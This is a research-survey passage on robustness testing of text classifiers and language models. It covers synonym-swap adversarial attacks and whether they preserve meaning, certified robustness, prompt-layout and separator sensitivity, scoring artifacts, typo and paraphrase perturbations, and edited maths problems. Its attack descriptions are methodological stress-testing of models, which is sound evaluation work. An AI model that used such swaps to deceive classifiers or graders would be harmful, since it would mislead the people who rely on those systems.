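Most successful examples contain several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted an example as valid only if every swap was. If a share q of swaps are valid and p(i) is the share of examples with i swaps, the estimated share of valid examples is

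$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

If each swap independently has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, an example with two swaps has about a 6% chance of preserving it, and one with three has about a 1.4% chance. Over all the examples, an estimated 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve the meaning.

This calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, the true share of valid examples is higher. In the extreme case where a text's swaps are either all good or all bad, the figure for TextFooler would be 24% instead of about 4%. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, partly because people are less willing to accept several changes together than one at a time.

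Many of the bad swaps come from ignoring context. PWWS, one of the four attacks, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for something. In a review that says "I highly recommend it", only "commend" fits, but PWWS allows both. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) classified 26,600 PWWS swaps in news articles. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense.

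Chiang and Lee examined words' 30 nearest neighbors in the kind of embedding space that TextFooler uses. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. This test is strict because it counts only the synonyms WordNet lists, and readers may accept others.

### Four constraints, and the label

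Morris and colleagues describe four constraints that a change to a text might have to meet, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the *meaning* constraint, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the *grammar* constraint. The *overlap* constraint limits how many characters may differ, which excludes heavy misspellings such as "5umm3r's". The *non-suspicion* constraint requires that the text not look altered, and "Am I gonna compare thee" fails it because "gonna" is too modern for Shakespeare.

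Which constraints matter depends on who is making the change. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone sharing an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the changes because the readers are complicit. TextFooler was meant to produce text that was both grammatical and natural, but often the result was neither. In 50% of its examples, a grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before, and people could tell altered film reviews from real ones 69% of the time.

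Robust error depends on whether the reference label stays the same. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but Morris and colleagues give a counterexample in which the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

The correct label can also stay the same when a swap changes the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes a review that calls a film one of the dullest the writer has ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier's answer became positive. People who read the altered review still gave it the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest was hostile. The classifier was wrong, even though "neatest" isn't a synonym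 for "dullest".

One study tested whether people could write better swaps than software. Forty-three people edited 170 film reviews, replacing words without adding or removing any. They were told to keep the meaning and the grammar, and they saw the classifier's answer after each attempt. They changed its answer on 48.8% of the reviews. Only 58% of these successful edits kept the original sentiment, as judged by other raters, compared with 93% for TextFooler.

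When the human editors failed to change the classifier's answer, 90% of their edits kept the sentiment. The difference suggests a selection effect. An accurate classifier changes its answer when a review really changes from negative to positive, so selecting only the edits that change its answer also selects many of those that failed to keep the sentiment. All these percentages may be slightly too high, because Mozes and colleagues excluded 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

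The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured both label and meaning. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants first labeled texts without seeing the other version. Later they compared altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows five of the attacks.

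| Texts | Labeled correctly | Suspected of computer alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabeled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler, the difference was not statistically significant. That fits the 92% agreement in the original TextFooler study, while the score of 2.47 fits the later finding that the meaning often changes. If the task is only to tell positive reviews from negative ones, most of TextFooler's examples reveal errors by the classifier. BAE's examples are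 much weaker evidence of such errors, because people labeled them only slightly more accurately than if they had guessed between two options.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that software is unreliable at detecting grammatical errors. People said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, but the checker that Morris's group had used detected errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

### Proofs over lists of synonyms

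Two groups tried to certify that classifiers were robust to every allowed swap. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each position i in a text x a list S(x, i) of allowed words, including the original. The perturbation set contains every text that can be made by choosing one word from each list. The median IMDB film review has 10³¹ such texts.

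The proof uses the same interval arithmetic as the certificate for the digit classifier. Each word w enters the network as a list of numbers φ(w). For each position i and each coordinate j, the method finds the smallest and largest values among the allowed words:

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j.$$

From there, the calculation runs as it did for the pixel ranges.

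The best model had a certificate for 74.2% of the reviews, compared with 0.1% for an ordinarily trained model of the same type. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary model.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed at most three swaps per sentence, using pairs from a paraphrase database. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions, so they could also test every version directly. A model trained for certification classified every version correctly for 76.5% of the sentences, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary model. One swap changed "fails loudly" to "fails aloud", which is odd English but still a complaint, and the classifier they tested wrongly changed its answer to positive.

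As with the digits, these proofs are only as good as the perturbation set, which here is defined by the synonym lists. If an allowed combination of swaps turns a certified positive review into a negative one, the certificate guarantees that the model will wrongly label the new version positive.

Jia and colleagues took their lists from the genetic attack that Morris's group later scored at 2.70. They relied on its creators' finding that people still gave the altered texts their original labels. The low score doesn't apply directly to their substitutions, because the original attack could replace the same word repeatedly and drift from its meaning. Jia's group allowed only one replacement per word, chosen from the original word's list. The faster genetic attack in the table above includes these changes, and people did not label its texts significantly worse than the originals.

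That is fairly good evidence for the lists, but it covers only the texts that one attack found while trying to mislead a classifier. A review can have 10³¹ versions, too many for people to read, so finding the invalid ones would take a search for combinations that change people's answers, like the search Tramèr and colleagues ran on digits. The sets in Huang's study are easier to check, since no sentence has more than 49 versions with a single swap.

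The lists of allowed swaps may include some that change the meaning. When Jia and colleagues grouped words by following chains of neighbors, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The certificate allows only one step along such a chain. But somewhere between "excellent" and "terrible" the words stop being praise, either at a single step or gradually over several, and a word near that point can have a neighbor on the other side.

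The lists are also too short for many words. Nearly half the vocabulary has no neighbors, so the certificate doesn't cover any replacement for those words. It also doesn't cover added words, deleted words or rephrased sentences.

Training on synonym lists can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that certified training made models more robust to synonym swaps but more vulnerable to antonym swaps. The paper uses "fickle" for over-sensitivity and "obstinate" for over-invariance.

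These certificates apply to small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the interval method gave no usable result for BERT, because the bounds it computes widen exponentially with the number of layers. SAFER, another method in that comparison, gained some robustness by linking many words with unrelated meanings, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%.

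### Synonym swaps and newer language models

Newer studies test language models that answer questions directly, and often use another language model to choose the synonyms. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 to rewrite the questions in three benchmarks, then tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonym swaps lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changing the sentence structure but keeping the words lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that the models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

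The paper's own example casts doubt on whether the swaps kept the meaning. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The rewritten version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", although Llama had been instructed to preserve technical terms. A student who knew the theory might still work out the answer, but the question is now harder and partly tests whether someone can decode an unfamiliar name.

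The 18 models that scored above 60% on the original questions all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. These similar losses could mean that the rewriting damaged some of the questions, or that the models all depend on standard terms. To tell which, people would have to answer the rewritten questions. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, the researchers told Llama to leave that phrase unchanged, and no model lost more than 5.8 points. This suggests that damaged answers explain part of the drop on MMLU, although the two tests differ in other ways.

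*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found a similar problem when a language model graded students' answers. Of the changes tested, which included typos and scanning errors, synonym swaps made the grades least reliable, while paraphrasing had almost no effect. The study examined two swapped answers that the model had marked wrong, and reports that the model can do this when a swap changes the meaning or breaks the grammar. If the swap changed what the student's answer meant, marking the new answer wrong may be correct.

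## Prompt layout, typos and rewording in language model tests

A language model's accuracy on a test can depend on how the prompts are formatted. Replacing a colon with a dash, or "Answer" with "ANSWER", looks safer than swapping synonyms because every word stays the same. Anyone who turns test questions into prompts makes many such choices, including how to label the parts, where to put line breaks and how to mark the answer options. Researchers rarely reported these choices because they assumed they hardly mattered. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured their effect in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy.

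### A grammar of equivalent layouts

Sclar and colleagues define the perturbation set with a grammar, which is a list of rules for building prompt layouts from fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separator, the spacing between fields and the capitalization of the descriptor. In a list of options, they can also change the numbering (such as A to 1 or I) and the brackets around it. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order, with the same descriptors apart from capitalization. "Passage:" may become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". The researchers wrote the rules by hand and excluded combinations that look unnatural. They assume that equivalent layouts mean the same thing, which few readers would dispute.

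Renumbering the options does change the correct output, though. In an example from the FormatSpread paper, the question is which of two words comes first in a sentence, and the correct answer is "B". If the options become I and II, the correct answer becomes "II". The FormatSpread testing tool changes the instruction and the worked examples to match. A model that still answered "B" would be wrong, so "the same answer" has to mean the same option, even when its label changes.

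They measure sensitivity as the *spread*, the gap between the best and worst layouts:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D),$$

where m is the model's accuracy on dataset D with layout pᵢ. Robust error looks for the worst change to each input separately. The spread applies one layout to the whole dataset, so it is less demanding and can miss changes on individual questions. If a model gets different questions right under two layouts but the same number of them, the spread is zero.

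Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts each, the median spread was 7.5 points. The 76-point gap came from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Using larger models, adding more worked examples to the prompt and training on instructions did not remove the problem. Ten layouts are a small sample, so the researchers also searched through 320. Their search tries each layout on small batches of questions, with most batches going to the layouts that look best or worst so far. The median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 87.6, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.2.

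No layout was good for every model. A layout that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on the layout. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points on one layout, the trailing model led by at least two points on a different layout about 14% of the time.

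### Changing one separator character

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. Prompts for MMLU, the general-knowledge test, usually begin with several worked examples, and the researchers varied only the separator between them. They tried 30 separators, including a line break and various punctuation marks.

| Model | Best separator | Accuracy | Worst separator | Accuracy |
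|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | line break | 52.0% | & | 33.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ! | 60.2% | ? | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ! | 65.0% | # | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ! | 80.2% | ) | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | @ | 78.6% | ? | 33.0% |

Someone could put any of the three smaller models in first place by choosing the separator. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, so its result with the question mark was unusually low. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had spreads of only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

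The separator itself may carry meaning. Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator, and the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a test of common sense rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. They describe this as a gain in robustness, although a higher average doesn't show that the spread became smaller. The gain does suggest that the model had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began. A question mark right after an example's answer might also read as doubt about that answer, which could explain why it was the worst choice for two of the five models.

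### Which outputs count as the same

The scoring method can also create differences. In one of Sclar's tasks, the model sorts short passages into four types of stereotype. When Sclar and colleagues took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When they used exact matching, which checks whether the model's written output begins with the correct answer, what appears to be the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%.

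Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They first scored multiple-choice questions the usual way, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They then showed Gemini 2.0 Flash the question and the model's full reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer, which it was also given.

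With the first method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The templates help explain the difference. Some label the options with letters and others with digits. One tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:". If a model is about to write "I have chosen option B", comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as its first word reveals little about which option it would choose. An accuracy of 25% matches random guessing among four options, so on the worst template the scoring may have measured almost nothing of the model's ability to answer the questions.

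The judge also made model rankings more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Each row compares the same set of models under both scoring methods. The last column gives the share of questions on which human labelers marked one model's answers as all right or all wrong across the 12 templates.

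| Benchmark | Rank agreement, rule-based scoring | Rank agreement, LLM judge | Same correctness under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
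| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

Rule-based scoring worked as well as the judge on MATH because the scoring software simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them. On NarrativeQA, the rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

A robustness specification therefore needs more than a set of inputs. It also has to define which outputs count as the same and how the correct output should change when the prompt requires a different form. If t is a change to the prompt, t′ the matching change to the answer, and ≈ means "counts as the same answer", the requirement is

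$$f(t(x)) \approx t'(f(x)).$$

For a typo, t′ leaves the answer alone. When the options change from letters to Roman numerals, t′ turns "B" into "II".

A rule for deciding which outputs are equivalent can be wrong, just as a list of synonyms can. Hua and colleagues had three students label 3,600 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students' majority labels agreed with the judge at 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where it is harder to tell whether two short phrases mean the same thing. The choice of judge also affected one result. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

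Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often software could read a model's answers, using five prompt formats, seven tasks and four models. Accuracy varied across formats by an average of 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. In one format, the prompt told the model to answer in JSON, a standard data format, and not to use Markdown, a system of formatting marks. Phi-4 still began 85% of its answers in this format with a Markdown code marker. The software could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers in this format and marked 0.7% correct.

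Across all models, tasks and formats, the correlation between readability and accuracy was 0.83. Some correlation is inevitable because the scoring counts every unreadable answer as wrong. Mehta also cut off each output after 24 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves very little room in a format that requires reasoning before the answer. This limit may have caused some of the unreadable answers.

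### What a stable average can hide

In the human-labeled data from Hua and colleagues, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, its correctness depended on the template. On GPQA, correctness depended on the template for 48% of questions.

A low standard deviation doesn't rule this out, because gains and losses can cancel. Those changes still matter to a user who asks one question, though someone comparing models can ignore them. The 27% also includes questions for which only one of the 12 templates gave a different result, so the model wasn't necessarily unreliable on all of them under most wordings.

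### Typos, padding and other changes to the question

Hua's templates leave the question unchanged. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also alter the question, often heavily. They call a change valid if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. This criterion doesn't require the question to keep the same meaning.

Their changes fall into four groups:

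- *Word-level* changes include typos, merged or split words, extra spaces, and the deletion of short words such as "of".
- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the question.

The changes in the first group are more extensive than a single typo. By default, the typo generator alters each word with a probability of 50%, and the spacing change inserts up to ten spaces after about a tenth of all characters.

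To check validity, the researchers had GPT-5 compare 2,400 original questions with versions containing typos, deleted words, merged words or split words. It rated 99.8% of these versions as keeping the crucial information. The five failures involved words such as "greater than", or deletions that made the relation between two quantities unclear. Three experts also labeled 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and change, 840 in all, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

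With that level of agreement, more questions could be damaged than the 99.8% suggests. If GPT-5 also accepted nearly every pair in the experts' sample, most of the disagreements must be pairs that the experts rejected. The share of damaged questions could then be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. If a model's accuracy on those questions fell from 79% to the 25% expected from guessing, its overall accuracy would drop by about 3 points without any over-sensitivity.

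Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst change lowered a model's average accuracy by about 21 points. Putting quotation marks around the text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks lowered it to 10.7%, far below chance. The software scores only a letter inside a marked answer field, and many outputs probably had no readable letter there. The largest drops may therefore partly reflect the scoring problem that Hua's group describes.

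### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

A wrong answer can mean that a question is too hard for the model or that the model fails on a particular version of it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the scores. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

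The first term measures how much the average score differs between questions. The second measures how much the score varies between versions of the same question. For example, take four questions in four versions each:

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
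| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Half of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four averages have a variance of 0.125, which is the part due to stable differences in difficulty. The variances in the last column average 0.125, which is the part due to the prompt. The *brittleness score* is the prompt's share of the total, here 50%.

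The four versions have accuracies of 75%, 50%, 50% and 25%, a spread of 50 points. If the scores for question D were 0, 0, 1 and 1 instead, all four versions would have an accuracy of 50% and the spread would be zero, but the brittleness score would still be 50%.

For most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, it accounted for more than a quarter. A model can have a high brittleness score and still rarely fail. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right in half of their versions. It is right 99% of the time, but its brittleness score is about 50% because no question is consistently too hard for it. The score also depends on which changes the test includes, and harsher ones would raise it.

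### Results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The table shows the largest average drop in accuracy in each group, in percentage points, and the change that caused it. Before any change, accuracy was 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 74.0% for GPT-5.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 (extra spaces) | 9.3 (typos) |
| Padding | 1.9 (quotation marks) | 0.8 (quotation marks) |
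| Augmentation | 1.6 (explanatory restatement) | 4.8 (explanatory restatement) |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 (new sentence structure) | 5.7 (new sentence structure) |

Claude's largest drop, which came from extra spaces, is fairly good evidence of over-sensitivity, because adding spaces deletes nothing and a patient reader can ignore them. However, a space in the middle of a number could mislead anyone.

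GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures don't show how it would do with more. Padding hardly affected it, and typos and deleted words did the most harm. The other ten changes each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, whether they reworded the whole question or only put spaces around punctuation. It is odd that such different changes had such similar effects. Each figure comes from a single run, so ordinary variation between runs could partly explain this, and that variation counts towards the brittleness score too. The intervals are also wide because there are only six benchmarks. GPT-5's drop from paraphrasing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

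### How far the two findings conflict

The two studies mostly test different changes. Hua's group varied the instructions and layout around an intact question, while the largest drops for commercial models in Brittlebench came from damage to the question's words. Padding, which is closest to a pure change of layout, lowered both commercial models' scores by less than 2 points. A model can therefore perform well with a new template and still do poorly when half the words in a question contain typos.

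Their estimates of instability within a question are also closer than the headlines suggest. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how well the 12 templates agree on which answers are correct. With n templates, it converts into a brittleness score as follows:

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{total}}} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\kappa).$$

Their overall kappa of 0.81 gives a score of about 17%. For Gemma-2, the score is about 21% on ARC-Challenge and 30% on GPQA. These figures are based on human labels, so a rigid scoring rule can't explain them. They are similar to the scores of more than 25% for Claude and GPT-5, but well below the 50% for many open models.

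Unreadable answers don't explain all of the effect in the newer study either. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which software couldn't extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. The drop was only slightly smaller when Claude reasoned step by step first, from 93.0% to 90.6%. Some of the remaining drop may come from changes that removed information needed to answer the question.

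The two studies disagree more about rankings. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. One swap between neighbors in a ranking of six lowers the rank correlation only to 0.94. For most changes, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91, but it was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Hua's group found agreement of 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.50 on GPQA, even with a judge. Neither result supports trusting a narrow lead measured with a single prompt.

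Hua and colleagues make a strong case that rigid scoring produced the largest swings, but the evidence from both studies still suggests a smaller amount of real over-sensitivity.

### Rewording whole questions

Paraphrases raise the problem of validity again, since a language model usually writes them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks, using five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU.

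The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a different measure of rank agreement from Hua's, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and paraphrasing is unlikely to reverse gaps that large.

Among the smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, which would happen if they always chose the same option number.

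Lunardi and colleagues didn't have people check the paraphrases. Part of their evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning is that models gave more different answers as the researchers added versions. But adding versions can't reduce the number of different answers, and damaged questions would increase it too. Another concern is that they told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and to complete any sentence fragments in a natural way. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, models read the beginning of a situation and choose which of four endings comes next, so completing an unfinished beginning could supply an ending before the tested model sees the options.

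In a smaller study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found similar drops and was more open about this weakness. Two small models paraphrased questions for each other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Manual inspection showed that some paraphrases had added or lost information. Some other errors seemed to come from the strict answer format.

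When people did rate the paraphrases, the drops were mostly small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in Brittlebench, and about 98% of the ratings from three annotators were 4 or 5 out of 5. Without worked examples in the prompt, seven of the eight models, all but GPT-5, lost less than 1.2 points even on the worst type of paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.1 points when words were replaced, compared with the average of 7.7 that Kostić and colleagues found on MMLU with synonym swaps like "Ladder of necessities". The two studies tested different models, but the quality of the rewording also differed. Romanou and colleagues add that a language model's paraphrases may be easier for other models to read than what people write, which would make the drops in Brittlebench too small.

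A score can also drop after paraphrasing because the model was trained on the benchmark and memorized its original wording, which inflated the original score. Lunardi and colleagues found hints that scores fell for more models on older benchmarks, as we would expect if this were the cause, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Training models to ignore the wording

One remedy is to train a model on several phrasings of each instruction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on four models. On average, 54% of the variation within an example came from which phrasing was paired with which example. A phrasing that helps with one question may hurt on another, so choosing a single best prompt can't solve the problem. This fits Sclar's finding that no layout is good for every model.

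Different phrasings can conflict when a model trains on several at once. For each phrasing, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move to reduce the error. Sadrieh found that for 57% of parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels out about a fifth of their total size.

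One of the proposed methods, Prompt-TIES, handles these conflicts in three steps. It discards the smallest updates, finds the majority direction for each parameter, and averages only the updates in that direction. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards updates at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variation within an example and reduced accuracy only slightly. Other methods, such as adding more phrasings or penalizing differences between outputs, raised accuracy but did not reliably make the model more consistent.

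In this setup, each template produces both a prompt and its expected response. If two templates require different forms of answer, the model learns the right form for each, so the training doesn't force identical outputs. The training still relies on the templates being valid.

The training data also have to contain the kind of variation the model should ignore. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with randomly varied separators, but it remained just as sensitive to the separators between worked examples. They suspect this was because their training data contained no prompts with worked examples.

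### When layout carries an instruction

Layout often indicates what the user wants, so a model that ignored all of it would be over-invariant. Option labels determine whether the answer should be "B" or "2", and a separator shows where an example ends. Quotation marks around a whole text can mean that the user wants to discuss it rather than have the model answer it.

Whether a badly formatted answer is an error depends on how it will be used. If Phi-4 puts the right answer inside a code marker, a person can still read it, and a test of knowledge should count it as correct. If the output goes straight into a program that accepts only plain JSON, the answer is useless, and the instruction explicitly ruled out the marker. The two uses need different rules for which outputs count as equivalent. When a program will read the output, Mehta recommends tools that restrict the model to valid JSON,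 since an instruction in the prompt is often not enough.

Spacing matters more in code than in ordinary English. Romanou and colleagues also applied their word-level changes to HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs. Qwen-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, mainly because the model copied the prompt's errors into its code. In one example, the split words "numbe r" and "i nt" appeared in the program, which then couldn't run. Someone who accidentally splits a word in a request still wants working code, so the model should have rejoined the words. But if a user misspells a function name and other programs already use that spelling, correcting it would break those programs.

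## Edited mathematics problems: which changes should alter the answer

Mathematics problems let researchers test for over-sensitivity and over-invariance together, because anyone can recalculate the correct answer after an edit. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The table shows three edits to this problem.

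| Edit | New text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | He picks 30 on Friday and 50 on Saturday | 30 + 50 + 60 = 140 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average | still 190 |
| Changed condition | On Sunday he picks half of his three-day total | 2 × (44 + 58) = 204 |

New numbers change the answer but not the method, so a model should follow the same steps. The added clause should not affect the answer, so a model that subtracts the five small kiwis is over-sensitive. The changed condition requires a different method, so a model that still doubles Friday's number and answers 190 is over-invariant.

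### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that may have leaked into models' training data. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

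Twenty-two of these models scored higher on the original 100 questions than on the new versions. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%), while Gemma2-9B's fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, and they varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason formally.

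Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model has a probability p of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

For Gemma2-9B, p is about 0.79, which gives 4.1 points. The measured value was 3.0.

They also found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may come from copying errors in the original table, which lists the same GSM-Symbolic score for Gemma-7B and its instruction-trained version, although their scores on the original questions differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share a score, despite a 13-point difference on the originals. But 100 original questions are too few to detect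 a drop of a few points in a single model. When Ivanova and colleagues tested groups of seven models together, they found weak evidence of a real decline.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question should get every renamed version right, and someone who doesn't should get every version wrong. Gemma2-9B got some versions right and others wrong, even when only the names changed. They say people would vary very little on such simple questions, but they report no test of people.

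### Whether the new numbers made the arithmetic harder

In the template that Mirzadeh's group uses as an illustration, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions use totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all three sums in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. One template isn't enough to determine how much of the overall drop comes from arithmetic, but it shows that the new questions aren't always equally hard.

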